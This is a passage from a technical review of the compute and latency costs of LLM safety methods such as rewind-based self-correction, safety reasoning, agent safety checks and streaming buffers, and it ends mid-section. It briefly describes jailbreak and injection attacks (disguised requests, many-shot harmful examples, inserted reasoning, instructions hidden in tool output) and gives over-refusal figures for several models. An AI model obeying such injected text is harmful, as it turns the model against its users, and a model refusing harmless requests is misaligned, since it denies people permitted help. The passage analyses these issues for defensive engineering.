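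### How much the shorter command saves

In responses that contained a correction, Sel and colleagues found that the RLBF model saved an average of 72.6 tokens compared with BSAFE, and the BSAFE+ model saved 68.3. BSAFE+ uses the same short command as the RLBF model but has had only the supervised stage of training. Compared with the same corrections rewritten in BSAFE's format, the RLBF model saved 79.1 tokens and BSAFE+ saved 74.8.

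The larger figures are the better measure of the command itself, because only the format differs. By the formulas above, the saving from the shorter command equals the length of the deleted passage, so the models were deleting about 75 to 79 tokens, or several sentences, at a time. An average correction by the RLBF model still wasted about 81 tokens, which is considerable but about half the roughly 160 wasted in the older format.

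Sel and colleagues convert the 68.3 and 72.6 tokens into about 2.5 to 3.5 seconds on hosted models and 5 to 10 seconds on edge devices (hardware close to the user, such as a phone). They base this on "typical serving speeds" without naming a system or giving a measurement. Dividing the tokens by the seconds gives about 20 to 29 tokens per second for hosted models and 7 to 15 for edge devices. At other speeds, a saving of 72.6 tokens is worth:

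| Speed for one request | Time saved per correction |
|---|---|
| 10 tokens per second | 7.3 s |
| 25 tokens per second | 2.9 s |
| 50 tokens per second | 1.5 s |
| 100 tokens per second | 0.7 s |
| 200 tokens per second | 0.4 s |

The hosted figure is therefore accurate only for a fairly slow service. By the lower bounds given earlier for LLaMA 2-13B on eight TPU chips, generating 72.6 tokens could take as little as 0.4 seconds for a single request, or 0.9 seconds when eight requests run together.

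The user may not notice the saving even on a slow hosted model. At 25 tokens per second, a server needs 16 seconds for 400 tokens. Someone who reads 6 tokens per second is then about 300 tokens behind and has some 50 seconds of reading left, so a correction that takes 3 seconds instead of 6 makes no difference to them. On an edge device that generates 7 tokens per second, the reader has less than 10 seconds of text left at the same point. An average correction takes about 12 seconds with the short command and 23 with the old one, so the reader waits about 2 seconds in one case and 13 in the other. (This assumes that the screen never shows the withdrawn passage.)

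These savings are all per correction, and Sel and colleagues don't report how often their models rewind, so the saving per request is unknown. If one request in 1,000 led to a rewind, the shorter command would save an average of less than a tenth of a token per request. The operator's bill would barely change, and the benefit would go to the few users whose answers contain a correction.

There is less evidence on the efficiency of BSAFE itself. Sel and colleagues claim a "minimal impact to efficiency" in their abstract and again in their conclusion, but they report no token counts or timings. They list as a limitation that the computation needed for backtracking "could be a factor in some deployments". The efficiency claim is plausible when the model doesn't rewind, but they later measured that copying the bad passage during a rewind adds dozens of tokens.

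### Text that stays in the model's context

Discarded text still has a cost after the user has lost sight of it, because it stays in the key-value cache.

Keeping discarded tokens in the cache adds little delay to a single answer. In the 500-token example, the restart leaves 421 of them there. With LLaMA 2-13B they take up about 340 megabytes, which eight TPU v5e chips can read in about 0.05 milliseconds. Reading them for each of the 500 tokens in the second attempt adds less than 0.03 seconds in total, whereas generating the 421 tokens takes at least 1.7 seconds on the same chips. The memory may matter more, because a busy server can handle fewer requests at once when each one has a larger cache. A rewind by count leaves only 22 unnecessary tokens in the cache, or about 18 megabytes.

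The overhead from discarded text can multiply in a long conversation. If the server carries the full sequence over to the next turn, the model has to attend to the discarded text when generating every later answer, and there is less room for the rest of the conversation. The server could instead carry over only the text that the user saw. It would then have to recompute the final answer's keys and values, because they depend on the discarded draft, but this prefill takes much less time than generating the answer did.

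The server could also delete the discarded text immediately. A token's keys and values never depend on later text, so the server could cut the cache back to the last good token, or to the end of the prompt for a restart, without reprocessing anything. This would save nearly all of the memory the discarded text takes up and the small overhead of reading it.

If the draft were removed, the model would be exactly where it was before the mistake. At temperature 0, it would write the same draft and reset, over and over. At higher temperatures it might write something different, but its context would contain no information that made the unsafe draft less likely. The retained draft and the reset command after it provide that information. They also match the training examples, in which the safe text always follows a failed attempt. Zhang and colleagues found that their models' answers after a reset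 are almost always safe. Neither they nor Sel and colleagues report a test with the draft removed, so it is unknown how much the draft contributes.

A developer might get most of both advantages by deleting the draft and leaving a short note in its place, such as "The previous attempt contained violence." The developer would have to train the model on that format and check that it doesn't refuse whenever it sees such a note.

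Zhang and colleagues mention in a footnote that the provider can instead discard the output and return a fixed refusal as soon as the model resets. In the 500-token example, the model would generate 421 tokens instead of 921, and the safety of the reply after the reset would no longer depend on the model. But if the model reset on a harmless request, the user would get a refusal, with no chance of a late but useful answer. This option could suit a service where one harmful answer would be very serious and tests have shown that resets on harmless requests are rare.

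### Two samples instead of one restart

An operator could instead use the compute that goes into discarded drafts to get a second answer from an ordinary model. A safety classifier checks the first answer, and the model tries again if the classifier flags it. Zhang and colleagues compared this approach, known as best-of-*k* sampling, with their own. They used temperature 1, since at temperature 0 a second try would produce the same answer. They also counted how many prompts led to at least one unsafe answer in ten tries, which is what a persistent attacker would care about.

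| Model | Unsafe, temperature 0 | Unsafe, one sample at temperature 1 | At least one unsafe answer in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma baseline | 10.8% | 25.2% | over 80% |
| Gemma with restarts | 6.1% | 7.6% | 39% |
| Llama baseline | 5.2% | 14.4% | 66% |
| Llama with restarts | 1.5% | 2.8% | 16% |

For both models, one sample from the restarting version was safer than the better of two baseline samples. The better baseline sample was therefore still unsafe on more than 2.8% of prompts for Llama and more than 7.6% for Gemma.

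If every prompt had the same 14.4% chance of an unsafe answer from the Llama baseline, both samples would be unsafe only 2.1% of the time (0.144²). The same calculation gives 6.4% for Gemma. The actual rates are higher, which means that unsafe answers are concentrated on certain prompts, and a model that fails on one of these will often fail on it again. The ten-sample results fit this explanation, since the Llama baseline gave at least one unsafe answer on 66% of prompts, compared with the 79% expected from equal chances. A second independent sample therefore helps little on the hardest prompts, whereas a restart lets the model try again with the failed attempt in its context.

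The comparison also overstates how safe best-of-two sampling would be in practice. It uses safety labels from Llama Guard 2 and assumes the method always picks a safe answer if at least one of the two is labeled safe. An operator's classifier would sometimes pick the unsafe one.

Zhang and colleagues add that generating twice is much less efficient than restarting. This is true if the server always generates two answers, which doubles the tokens. It can generate both at the same time, so the delay need not double, but the user has to wait for both answers and the check.

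It is less clearly true of the version they describe, in which the server tries again only after an unsafe answer. On harmful prompts, the Llama baseline would need a second attempt 14.4% of the time. The 12% throughput loss implies that the restarting model generated about 13.6% more tokens than it delivered. These overheads are similar, although the comparison is rough because the temperatures differ and unsafe answers tend to be longer than refusals. The restarting model is therefore safer while generating roughly the same amount of text.

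Most real traffic consists of harmless requests. On these, best-of-two sampling that always generates two answers adds 300 tokens to every 300-token answer. Generating a second answer only when the classifier flags the first adds almost no generated tokens, but the classifier still has to read every answer before the user can safely see it. A restarting model needs neither the second answer nor the classifier, and its restarts added only about 0.17 tokens per request in the earlier traffic example.

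## Tokens and delay from safety reasoning and repeated checks

Safety reasoning adds tokens even when the answer is safe, so its overhead depends mostly on how often the model reasons. A model can reason once before it answers, check every step, or check only the steps where it expects a problem. A step may be a paragraph of an answer, a stage of a calculation or one turn of a task that involves tools.

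### The three schedules

Suppose an answer has *n* steps. Reasoning before the answer takes *r* tokens, a single check takes *c* tokens, and a model that checks selectively does so on a share *q* of the steps. The extra tokens are:

- once before the answer: *r*
- a check at every step: *n* × *c*
- a check only where the model expects a problem: *q* × *n* × *c*

The number of steps is the length of the answer divided by the length of a step, so repeated checks add more overhead to longer answers, while reasoning once adds the same overhead at any length. The table below uses invented values of 40 for *r*, 20 for *c* and 10% for *q*.

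| Task | Steps | Once before the answer | Every step | One step in ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat answer, 120 tokens | 3 | 40 (33%) | 60 (50%) | 6 (5%) |
| Long reasoning, 4,000 tokens | 100 | 40 (1%) | 2,000 (50%) | 200 (5%) |
| Task with tools, 20 turns of 180 tokens | 20 | 40 (1%) | 400 (11%) | 40 (1%) |

As with retractions, deciding whether to check takes almost no compute. With these numbers, selective checking uses fewer tokens than reasoning once if the model averages fewer than two checks per answer.

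At 25 milliseconds per token, a single round of reasoning delays the first word by one second, and each check adds a half-second pause. Someone reading a chat answer would probably not notice the pauses. In a task with tools, nobody is reading along, so the pauses add up, and twenty checks make the task 10 seconds longer.

### Reflection in the middle of an answer

Ma and colleagues report the most detailed token counts, for REFLECTOR, their method for interrupting an answer with a reflection. They compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with their model after supervised training and again after reinforcement learning, using StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

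| Test set | Stage | Tokens per answer | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | Original | 296 | 0.235 |
| StrongREJECT | After supervised training | 392 (+33%) | 0.301 (+28%) |
| StrongREJECT | After reinforcement learning | 303 (+2%) | 0.249 (+6%) |
| GSM8K | Original | 228 | 0.201 |
| GSM8K | After supervised training | 251 (+10%) | 0.238 (+18%) |
| GSM8K | After reinforcement learning | 237 (+4%) | 0.219 (+9%) |

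The figures are averages over 500 samples per test set, but the paper lists only 313 StrongREJECT prompts, so either some prompts appear more than once or one of the numbers is wrong.

The times can't be how long a user would wait. Generating 296 tokens in 0.235 seconds means more than 1,250 tokens per second. For a single request, the chip would have to read about 16 gigabytes of weights more than 1,250 times a second, which requires roughly six times the memory bandwidth of an H100. The times are probably the duration of a large batch divided by the number of answers, so they're still useful for estimating server costs.

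The 2% increase on StrongREJECT also understates the overhead of reflection. The original model often complies with these requests, while the trained model refuses most of them, so shorter refusals may have offset much of the text the reflections added.

GSM8K is a cleaner comparison because both models try to solve every problem. The final model uses about 9 more tokens per answer. The reflection in the cyber attack example is about 45 tokens long. At that length, the model reflected on roughly one problem in five if the rest of the answer stayed the same length. Ma and colleagues don't report how often it reflects on harmless requests.

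The increase after supervised training occurred because the model learned to reflect whether or not anything was wrong. That stage used 1,500 disguised harmful requests and 500 general ones, and Ma and colleagues put the answers to both kinds into a format with reflection markers. Reinforcement learning then shortened the answers, but it is unclear why, since the published reward has no penalty for length.

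### A reward that can encourage needless reflection

REFLECTOR's reward, described earlier, consists of 1 point for a harmless final answer and a bonus, here 0.3, for reflecting first. The way the training combines the two parts strengthens the incentive to reflect needlessly. The model writes eight answers to each prompt, and the training rescales each part of the reward separately, according to how the eight answers differ. On an ordinary request that the model always answers harmlessly, the first part is the same for all eight answers and has no effect, so the training would teach the model only to reflect more. For example, if two of the eight answers contain a reflection, those two score +1.73 on the rescaled bonus and the other six −0.58, which become +0.52 and −0.17 after weighting by 0.3.

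The appendix suggests that the actual reward differed for some harmless prompts. It has separate instructions for mathematics, where the judge decides whether the final answer is correct. Refusing to solve a problem would then lose the main reward point, but a needless reflection before a correct answer would still earn the bonus. The appendix has no such instructions for harmless requests that look dangerous, where a needless reflection is most likely to end in a refusal.

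REFLECTOR raised accuracy on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K from 84.5% to 90.2%. Ma and colleagues attribute this gain to a general habit of checking one's work, but some of it could come from practice on mathematics problems if the reinforcement learning included them.

Ma and colleagues did not test over-refusal. They used only the 200 harmful prompts in XSTest and reported that the model gave no harmful answers. A model that refused every request would get the same result. Running XSTest's 250 harmless prompts as well would have shown whether the model also refuses safe requests.

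They did test larger bonuses:

| Reflection bonus | Harmless answers, toxic WildChat requests | Harmless answers, disguised requests (DRA) | MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | AdvGLUE (language tasks with misleading wording) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.4% | 83.7% | 45.1% | 59.6% |
| 0.3 | 81.2% | 92.3% | 45.2% | 68.3% |
| 0.5 | 79.4% | 91.7% | 44.0% | 63.4% |
| 0.8 | 77.0% | 92.1% | 42.2% | 60.0% |

Raising the bonus from 0.3 to 0.8 lowered both general scores and did not make the model safer. The first row is less reliable because its scores on WildChat, MMLU-Pro and AdvGLUE are identical to those of the model before reinforcement learning, which is unlikely to happen by chance and may be a copying error. If so, it is unclear whether a bonus helps at all.

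Raising the share of safety examples in the supervised training had a similar effect. It kept improving refusal of openly harmful requests, but too high a share lowered general knowledge scores. Ma and colleagues settled on three safety examples for each general one, while the full-restart models described earlier used about one safety example for every nine general ones. A developer who copies the 3:1 ratio should test for over-refusal first.

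### Checks in tasks with tools

An agent is a model that carries out a task over several turns by calling tools, such as a file system or a payment service. A single unsafe call can do damage that later text cannot undo, so the safety check has to come before the call. In *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026) train agents to check first, using a method called MOSAIC. In each turn, the model writes a plan and may then run a safety check, in which it considers possible harm, private data and whether the action can be undone. It then calls a tool, gives its answer, or calls a refusal tool that ends the task.

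The model learns when to check through reinforcement learning. It attempts each task four times, and a judge model compares the attempts in pairs. An attempt earns 1 point for each comparison it wins and half a point for a tie. It can earn up to 2 more points for using the correct format, and it loses points for long turns:

length penalty = max(0, (tokens in the turn − 400) ÷ 400)

A turn of 400 tokens or fewer loses no points, while one of 600 loses half a point. Adding a 50-token safety check to a turn already over 400 tokens therefore lowers its score by 0.125 points, while adding one to a short turn has no effect on the score. This could discourage checks in the longest and most complicated turns, where they may be most useful.

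AgentHarm, one of the tests, pairs harmful tasks with harmless ones that differ only in intent. The three models used the following numbers of safety tokens per turn:

| Model | Harmless tasks | Harmful tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, before training | 9 of 124 (7%) | 17 of 122 (14%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B, after | 36 of 182 (20%) | 37 of 188 (20%) |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, before | 15 of 1,172 (1%) | 88 of 983 (9%) |
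| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, after | 0 of 262 (0%) | 0 of 258 (0%) |
| Phi-4, before | 37 of 230 (16%) | 57 of 226 (25%) |
| Phi-4, after | 11 of 175 (6%) | 81 of 180 (45%) |

Agarwal and colleagues state that safety reasoning stays below 20% of all tokens, but in Phi-4 it reaches 45% on harmful tasks. This higher share is acceptable because Phi-4 is the only one of the three models that learned to use few safety tokens on harmless tasks and many on harmful ones, and its turns became shorter overall.

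Qwen2.5 learned to do something closer to checking at every step. It checks in 72% of turns, using about 50 tokens per check, and produces as many safety tokens on harmless tasks as on harmful ones. Its turns on harmless tasks became 47% longer, and safety text made up about half of the increase. Over a 20-turn task, the checks add about 720 tokens, or 18 seconds at 25 milliseconds per token.

Qwen3, by contrast, checks in only 0.1% of turns. Training shortened its turns on harmless tasks by 78%, which Agarwal and colleagues attribute partly to the length penalty. Much of the text removed was unproductive, because before this training the model often got stuck in reasoning loops. The share of harmless tasks it completed on a second test, Agent Security Bench, rose from 44% to 85%.

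The training affected refusals differently in each model. Phi-4's refusals fell from 43% to 19% on harmless AgentHarm tasks and from 94% to 88% on harmful ones. Qwen2.5's refusals of harmless tasks barely changed. Qwen3's rose from 13% to 23%, so dropping the explicit checks did not prevent over-refusal.

### A short verdict before the answer

*Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* proposes a much shorter form of reasoning before the answer. The model, R1-ALT, restates the request in one sentence, then gives a verdict with a reason in another. If the verdict is "harmful", it refuses at once. Otherwise it reasons about the task as usual.

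R1-ALT uses an average of 69 tokens per query, which the paper describes as 2 to 4 times more efficient than STAR-1 and 6 to 10 times more efficient than SafeChain. These multiples cover training and use together. If they applied to the 69 tokens alone, STAR-1 would use roughly 140 to 280 tokens per query and SafeChain roughly 410 to 690.

The paper doesn't state which prompts the 69 tokens refer to, but they were almost certainly harmful ones. Harmless requests still get the full reasoning of an R1 model, and that reasoning plus an answer would rarely fit into 69 tokens. The training data also suggest this, since about 900 of the 1,000 examples are harmful requests and the average example has 167 tokens. If the harmful examples average 69 tokens, the harmless ones must average about 1,050.

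The multiples therefore partly reflect that refusals are shorter than the answers of SafeChain models, which comply with most harmful requests in the paper's tests. For an operator with mostly harmless traffic, the relevant overhead is the one-sentence verdict, perhaps 20 tokens, added to reasoning the model would have written anyway. The paper doesn't measure this overhead separately.

A single sentence about safety can be enough because reasoning models already recognise harmful requests. In a test with harmful and harmless prompts, they almost always ranked the harmful ones as more dangerous, yet they complied with many of them. One model wrote that a sexist email would be unethical, then wrote the email because the user had asked for it. More reasoning about the danger would not have helped, because the model had already recognised the danger but did not reliably act on that judgement.

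Results from removing parts of the structure support this explanation. Without the verdict, the 7-billion-parameter model gave harmful answers to 31.5% of harmful requests, compared with 14.3% with the full structure. The opening restatement is harder to justify, because without it the same model gave harmful answers to only 1.7% of harmful requests, refused fewer harmless questions and scored slightly better on mathematics and coding. However, an 8-billion-parameter model lost 3.5 points on those subjects when the restatement was removed.

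A short verdict can still be wrong. The 7-billion-parameter R1-ALT refused 31.6% of the harmless XSTest questions, about as many as STAR-1, and one of them was how to kill a Python process. The choice of training examples made a large difference:

| Training examples | Harmful answers | Harmless XSTest questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000, none harmless | 2.3% | 84.4% |
| 1,000, of which 50 harmless | 11.2% | 51.6% |
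| 1,000, of which 100 harmless | 14.3% | 31.6% |
| 1,000, of which 500 harmless | 73.4% | 2.0% |
| 3,000, mix not stated | 10.4% | 2.4% |

Tripling the number of training examples reduced both kinds of mistake, whereas changing the mix reduced one and increased the other. Extra training examples don't lengthen each answer as longer reasoning does, so a developer whose model refuses too much should try adding examples first.

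### Whether the extra tokens make the model safer

Reasoning adds delay without making a model safer if whether the model will refuse is already determined before the reasoning starts. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) tests whether this happens in four open reasoning models: Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B.

Researchers recorded each model's internal representation of the first token of its reasoning and trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, to predict from it whether the final answer would be a refusal. Given one request that the model went on to refuse and one that it answered, the probe ranked them correctly 84% to 95% of the time, depending on the model. With a fixed cut-off, it predicted 76% to 88% of outcomes correctly, counting refusals and answers equally. A similar classifier that saw only the first word did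 little better than chance. The signal was weak for most of the prompt and became strong just before the model began generating.

Predicting a decision doesn't prove that the model has already made it. In a second experiment, Ri and colleagues had the models write eight chains of reasoning for each prompt, cut each chain at several points and generated eight final answers from each cut. If *q* is the share of refusals among the eight answers, their disagreement is 4*q*(1 − *q*), which is 0 when all eight agree and 1 when they split evenly. After the first 20% of the reasoning, the average disagreement was already below 0.2. An average of 0.2 would result if four cuts in five led to unanimous answers and one in five to an even split.

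Disagreement would also be zero if every continuation reversed the decision in the same way, because the eight answers would still agree. Comparing the models with reasoning on and off avoids this problem. With 32 answers per prompt in each mode, 70% to 97% of prompts kept the same majority decision. Reasoning changed the decision on the rest, but no model improved on both harmful and harmless requests. Three models complied more often with both, and GPT-OSS-20B refused more often.

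Many visible switches in the reasoning between favouring a refusal and favouring an answer also had no effect. Ri and colleagues generated 100 final answers from just before each switch and 100 from just after. In about 74% of cases, at least 95 of the 100 answers from before the switch already agreed.

These results are a good reason to try shorter safety reasoning. A model that is going to refuse can usually do so after the first fifth of its reasoning. Stopping there in a 1,000-token chain saves 800 tokens, or 20 seconds at 25 milliseconds per token. The saving is smaller for harmless requests because the model still needs the rest of the reasoning to do the task. R1-ALT similarly stops early only when it refuses.

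The probe can't simply replace the reasoning. At 88% accuracy, it would flag about 120 of every 1,000 requests that the model would have answered, if it makes both kinds of mistake at the same rate. It also predicts what the model will do, including any wrong refusals.

### When later reflection changes the outcome

Ri and colleagues tested requests where the prompt already contained everything the model needed to know. Ma and colleagues found that with the disguised requests REFLECTOR is meant for, harmful text appears only after about 20 tokens. On DRA, one such attack, the original Llama model gave a harmless answer in 10% of cases and REFLECTOR in 92%. STAIR, which puts the safety reasoning before the answer, reached 56%. This gap suggests that a check partway through the answer can catch what an earlier one misses, although REFLECTOR was also trained on DRA examples. Training it on three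 other kinds of disguised request instead gave nearly the same result.

In another test, the attacker put examples of harmful answers in the prompt. With 16 examples, the original model never withstood the attack, while REFLECTOR did in 72% of cases and wrote a reflection before each refusal. With no examples, REFLECTOR wrote a reflection before 85% of its refusals. This makes it plausible that the reflections caused some of the refusals, but counting only successful cases can't show how many would have happened without a reflection.

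When Ma and colleagues prevented the model from generating the reflection marker, its rate of harmless answers on DRA fell only from 92.3% to 90.8%. They conclude that the model has internalised the correction. It may have written the same reflection without the marker, or the training may have taught it to refuse without reflecting. Counting the tokens in the answers generated with the marker blocked would show which. If those answers were shorter and just as safe, an operator could block the marker permanently to save tokens.

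The evidence from agents on explicit safety checks is mixed. Agarwal and colleagues trained one version of Qwen2.5 with these checks and another with only ordinary planning and the refusal tool. The version without checks refused 59% of harmful AgentHarm tasks, compared with 87% for the version with them, but it completed 94% of the harmless tasks on Agent Security Bench, compared with 84%. Qwen3 almost never writes an explicit check, yet the success rate of instructions that attackers added directly to its prompt fell from 46% to 29% after training. Its ordinary reasoning may serve the same purpose as a check.

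Later text can also make a model less safe. In the AdvChain experiment described earlier, inserting a single thought in favour of helping turned many of the STAR-1 model's refusals into harmful answers. The early decision is stable when the model continues its own reasoning, but it can change when an attacker or a tool adds new text.

### Varying the computation per token

Another way to reduce the overhead is to do less work for each token. A transformer normally passes every token through a stack of layers, 32 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but some tokens can skip some layers. Li and Harris (2026), in *SafeDepth*, found that FlexiDepth, an existing layer-skipping method, raised the share of unsafe answers to WildJailbreak prompts from 8.3% to 41.7%. Restoring the skipped layers only while the model read the prompt lowered the share to 9.6%, whereas restoring them only while it wrote the answer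 lowered it to 36.4%. This fits Ri and colleagues' finding that much of the decision is readable by the end of the prompt.

SafeDepth adds a small router that decides, for each token at each layer, whether to run the layer or skip it. The router uses the token's current representation, the position of the layer and whether the model is processing the prompt or generating output. If it skips a layer, a much smaller network approximates the layer's output, and the model still computes the keys and values that later tokens need.

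Li and Harris first train the router to save computation without changing the text much. They then take prompts that led to unsafe answers, reverse the router's decisions at one layer, and generate the answer again. If the new answer is safe, they narrow the change down to single tokens and train the router to prefer it. They use harmless requests as controls against new refusals. The original model's weights stay fixed throughout.

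| | Ordinary Llama-3-8B | FlexiDepth | SafeDepth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation per GSM8K answer (trillions of operations) | 3.70 | 3.19 | 2.60 |
| GSM8K accuracy | 70.4% | 65.7% | 66.6% |
| Computation per WildJailbreak answer (trillions of operations) | 3.97 | 7.07 | 5.34 |
| Unsafe answers, WildJailbreak | 8.3% | 41.7% | 30.2% |
| Refused, harmless XSTest | 4.4% | 12.0% | 4.0% |
| Refused, harmless WildJailbreak | 21.9% | 5.5% | 8.6% |

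SafeDepth uses 30% less computation than the ordinary model on mathematics, partly because its answers are 13% shorter. On WildJailbreak it uses 35% more, because it complies more often and writes longer answers. It wrongly refuses fewer harmless WildJailbreak requests than the ordinary model and about as many on XSTest, where the difference is a single question. SafeDepth is a clear improvement on FlexiDepth for an operator who already wants to skip layers, but it gives more unsafe answers than the ordinary model on all five harmful test sets.

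Doing fewer operations may not shorten the wait much either, because the server still has to fetch a layer's weights if any request in the batch needs that layer. Li and Harris report times only for versions of SafeDepth, so the time saved compared with the ordinary model is unknown.

### Choosing a schedule

If a service needs written safety reasoning for short chat answers, a one-sentence verdict before the answer is the best of the three schedules. It delays the first word by about half a second at 25 milliseconds per token, and with enough training examples it doesn't have to cause many refusals. An operator can test whether the verdict reduces harm by making the server skip it and checking whether harmful answers become more common.

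A single safety verdict adds only a percent or two to the tokens in long reasoning, so the main question is whether to check again later. Routine checks at every step are hard to justify when the whole request is visible from the start. A reflection that the model writes only when its own text becomes harmful is a better precaution against disguised requests. The evidence against routine checks would be much weaker if an operator found that answers generated after all of the reasoning were clearly better than answers generated after a fifth of it, on both harmful and harmless requests.

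Agents need checks during the task, because a web page or a file can introduce a harmful instruction long after the first turn. Selective checks make sense if the model actually makes them, but the trained Qwen3 hardly ever does, and attacks hidden in tool output still succeeded 43% of the time. To test whether the model checks too rarely, an operator can run the same tasks with a check forced in every turn by having the server insert the token that opens one. If far fewer attacks succeed and harmless tasks still finish, the model is checking too rarely. The operator could then force checks only after tool output from outside sources and before actions that can't be undone, or use a separate model to do the checking.

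## Showing text as it is generated when it may be withdrawn

Most chat services stream their answers, sending each token to the user as soon as the model generates it. Users can start reading long before the answer is complete. If the model corrects itself, some of the text it withdraws may already be on the screen.

The operator can show text as soon as the model generates it and retract it when necessary, hold back the latest few tokens, or hold back the whole answer until the model has finished. Showing text immediately gives the shortest wait but exposes every unsafe draft. Holding back more text hides more corrections but makes the user wait longer for the first word.

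### How much to hold back

A sliding hold-back buffer holds the latest *B* tokens. The server releases the oldest token each time a new one arrives, and releases the rest when the answer is complete. If the model generates *v* tokens per second, the buffer delays the first visible text by *B* ÷ *v* seconds but does not delay the end of the answer.

For a 300-token answer at 50 tokens per second, the options compare as follows:

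| Tokens held back | Extra wait for the first text | Partial rewinds that stay unseen | Draft tokens shown before a restart at token 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 s | None | 200 |
| 20 | 0.4 s | Up to 20 tokens | 180 |
| 75 | 1.5 s | Up to 75 tokens | 125 |
| 150 | 3 s | Up to 150 tokens | 50 |
| Whole answer | 6 s | All | 0 |

A full restart can come at any point in the answer, so the server can be sure of hiding it only by holding back the whole answer. The 6-second wait also applies only if the model doesn't restart. If it restarts after 200 tokens and then writes a 300-token answer, the user looks at an empty screen for about 10 seconds. Zhang and colleagues measured an average delay of one second for full restarts, but that doesn't include the wait for the rest of the answer, because they stopped timing when the server generated the first token that wasn't withdrawn.

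For partial rewinds, Sel and colleagues write that "a small buffer" allows nearly real-time correction. But their models delete an average of 75 to 79 tokens per correction, so even with a 75-token buffer, users would still see part of the text that a typical correction deletes. On a phone that generates 10 tokens per second, that buffer would delay the first word by 7.5 seconds.

A server that releases text in blocks hides fewer rewinds than one with a sliding buffer of the same size, because its buffer is empty after each release. If blocks contain *C* tokens and a rewind of *X* tokens is equally likely at any point, the chance that it stays hidden is 1 − *X* ÷ *C*. With 75-token blocks, a 40-token rewind stays hidden 47% of the time, whereas a 75-token sliding buffer always hides it.

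A correction also shrinks the buffer. Suppose the model rewinds 60 of the 75 tokens in a sliding buffer. If the server waits for the buffer to refill, the visible text stops for about 1.2 seconds. If the server keeps releasing one token for each new one, the reader notices nothing, but the buffer now holds only 15 tokens and can hide only short corrections.

### Releasing text at reading speed

If a model generates 50 tokens per second and a user reads 6 tokens per second, the user has read only 12% of the text at any point during generation. When the model withdraws a 75-token passage, this user has reached it only if it began within about the first 10 tokens of the answer. Many partial rewinds would therefore remove text that was on the screen but not yet read, although people who skim may have seen it.

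The server can release text at reading speed until the model has finished, then show the rest at once. As with ordinary streaming, the first word appears immediately and the complete answer is available after 6 seconds. After 1.7 seconds the server is holding back 75 tokens, and the amount keeps growing. The reader sees a rewind only if it reaches into the first 12% of the text generated so far. A restart after 40 tokens would take back about 5 visible tokens, often just an opening phrase.

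Releasing text slowly works poorly if the model generates it only slightly faster than people read, because the server then holds back very little. It would also annoy users who skim or who want to copy code from the middle of an answer. The operator could add a short initial buffer to cover the first few words too.

### The output handler

In Sel and colleagues' method, a program called the output handler carries out the model's rewind commands, which consist of a violation token and a number token. With a sliding buffer, it could work like this:

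1. When an ordinary token arrives, the handler adds it to the buffer and releases the oldest token if the buffer is full.
2. When a violation token arrives, the handler stops releasing text.
3. When the next token gives the number, the handler deletes that many tokens from the end of the buffer.
4. The handler adds the tokens that follow, and the user sees one continuous text.

The second step matters because the two commands take time to generate. If the handler kept releasing text in the meantime, a 75-token buffer would hide rewinds of at most 73 tokens.

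The handler has to count tokens, not words or characters. One token may be part of a word, and an emoji may take several, so the handler should keep the list of tokens and convert it to text again after each deletion. If the model gives too small a number, the beginning of the unsafe passage stays in the answer. Sel and colleagues don't report how often their models give the right number.

Repeated rewinds need an explicit rule for which tokens to count. Suppose the model deletes 30 tokens, writes 10 new ones and then issues a command to delete 20. If the handler counts everything the model has generated, the last 20 tokens include the 10 new ones, the two earlier commands and 8 tokens that are already gone, so only the 10 new tokens disappear. If it counts only text that is still in the answer, it also removes 10 older tokens. Sel and colleagues describe the command as removing the last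 tokens generated before it, which suggests the first reading, but they don't discuss this case. A developer has to use the same rule in training and in the handler.

When a rewind reaches further back than the buffer, the handler can either delete the visible text from the user's device or end the answer with a fixed message. The operator could also use a logit bias to block commands with numbers larger than the buffer, since each number is part of a command token. But the model might then output a smaller number and leave part of the passage in place, so this would need testing.

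### Text that a client has already used

The client is the program that receives the stream, such as a web page or voice assistant. It needs a message specifying where to cut the text, such as "delete everything after character 1,240", and a signal that text up to a certain point is final. A client that can only add text will display the unsafe draft followed by its replacement.

The client can replace a withdrawn passage with a short notice, so the user doesn't mistake the change for a technical fault. Screen readers need to announce the notice too, because they may be partway through reading the passage aloud.

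Spoken words can't be taken back, but speech is usually much slower than generation. If a voice speaks about 3 tokens per second while the model generates 50, nearly all of the generated text is waiting in a queue to be spoken. The client can usually delete a withdrawn passage from this queue before the user hears it. If the voice has already spoken part of the passage, the client can only stop and say that the last statement was wrong. When the model runs on a slow device, the queue is much shorter, so the operator may need to delay the start of speech.

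If the client saves an answer only when it is final, it doesn't have to find and replace every copy of a withdrawn draft, including those in the chat history, search indexes and phone notifications. The operator still has to log withdrawn drafts to measure false triggers, but should store them separately and restrict access to them.

Actions taken on withdrawn text are the hardest to undo. A client that runs each line of code as it arrives, or sends a payment as soon as an amount appears, may act on text that the model then withdraws. It should wait until the command is complete and can no longer be withdrawn. If the client has already carried out the command, a rewind can remove the words but not the effect, and the model needs to be told in a new message that the action happened. If the client is another language model, it also has to delete the withdrawn text from its own context, or the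 text may still influence its answer.

### Checking each sentence with a separate model

Unlike a self-correcting model, a separate checking model has to read the text before judging it, which takes time and hardware. Operators can use a checking model with any language model, so the time and hardware it needs are a useful comparison for anyone deciding whether self-correction is worth training.

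Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SentGuard*, trained a checker with 4 billion parameters that reads the request and the answer so far at the end of each sentence. The server shows a sentence only after the checker has approved it. Let *N* be the number of tokens in the answer, *M* the number of sentences, *D* the time per check and *v* the generation speed. The time to a complete answer is:

- one check at the end: *N* ÷ *v* + *D*
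- a check after each sentence, with generation paused: *N* ÷ *v* + *M* × *D*
- a check after each sentence, in parallel with generation: *N* ÷ *v* + (*M* − 1) × Δ + *D*

Here Δ is how much longer a check takes than writing the next sentence:

Δ = max(0, *D* − *N* ÷ (*M* × *v*))

Yu and colleagues' average answer has 160 tokens in 16 sentences, and a check takes 36 milliseconds. (The sentences are so short because their software also splits text at commas.) At 50 tokens per second, the results are:

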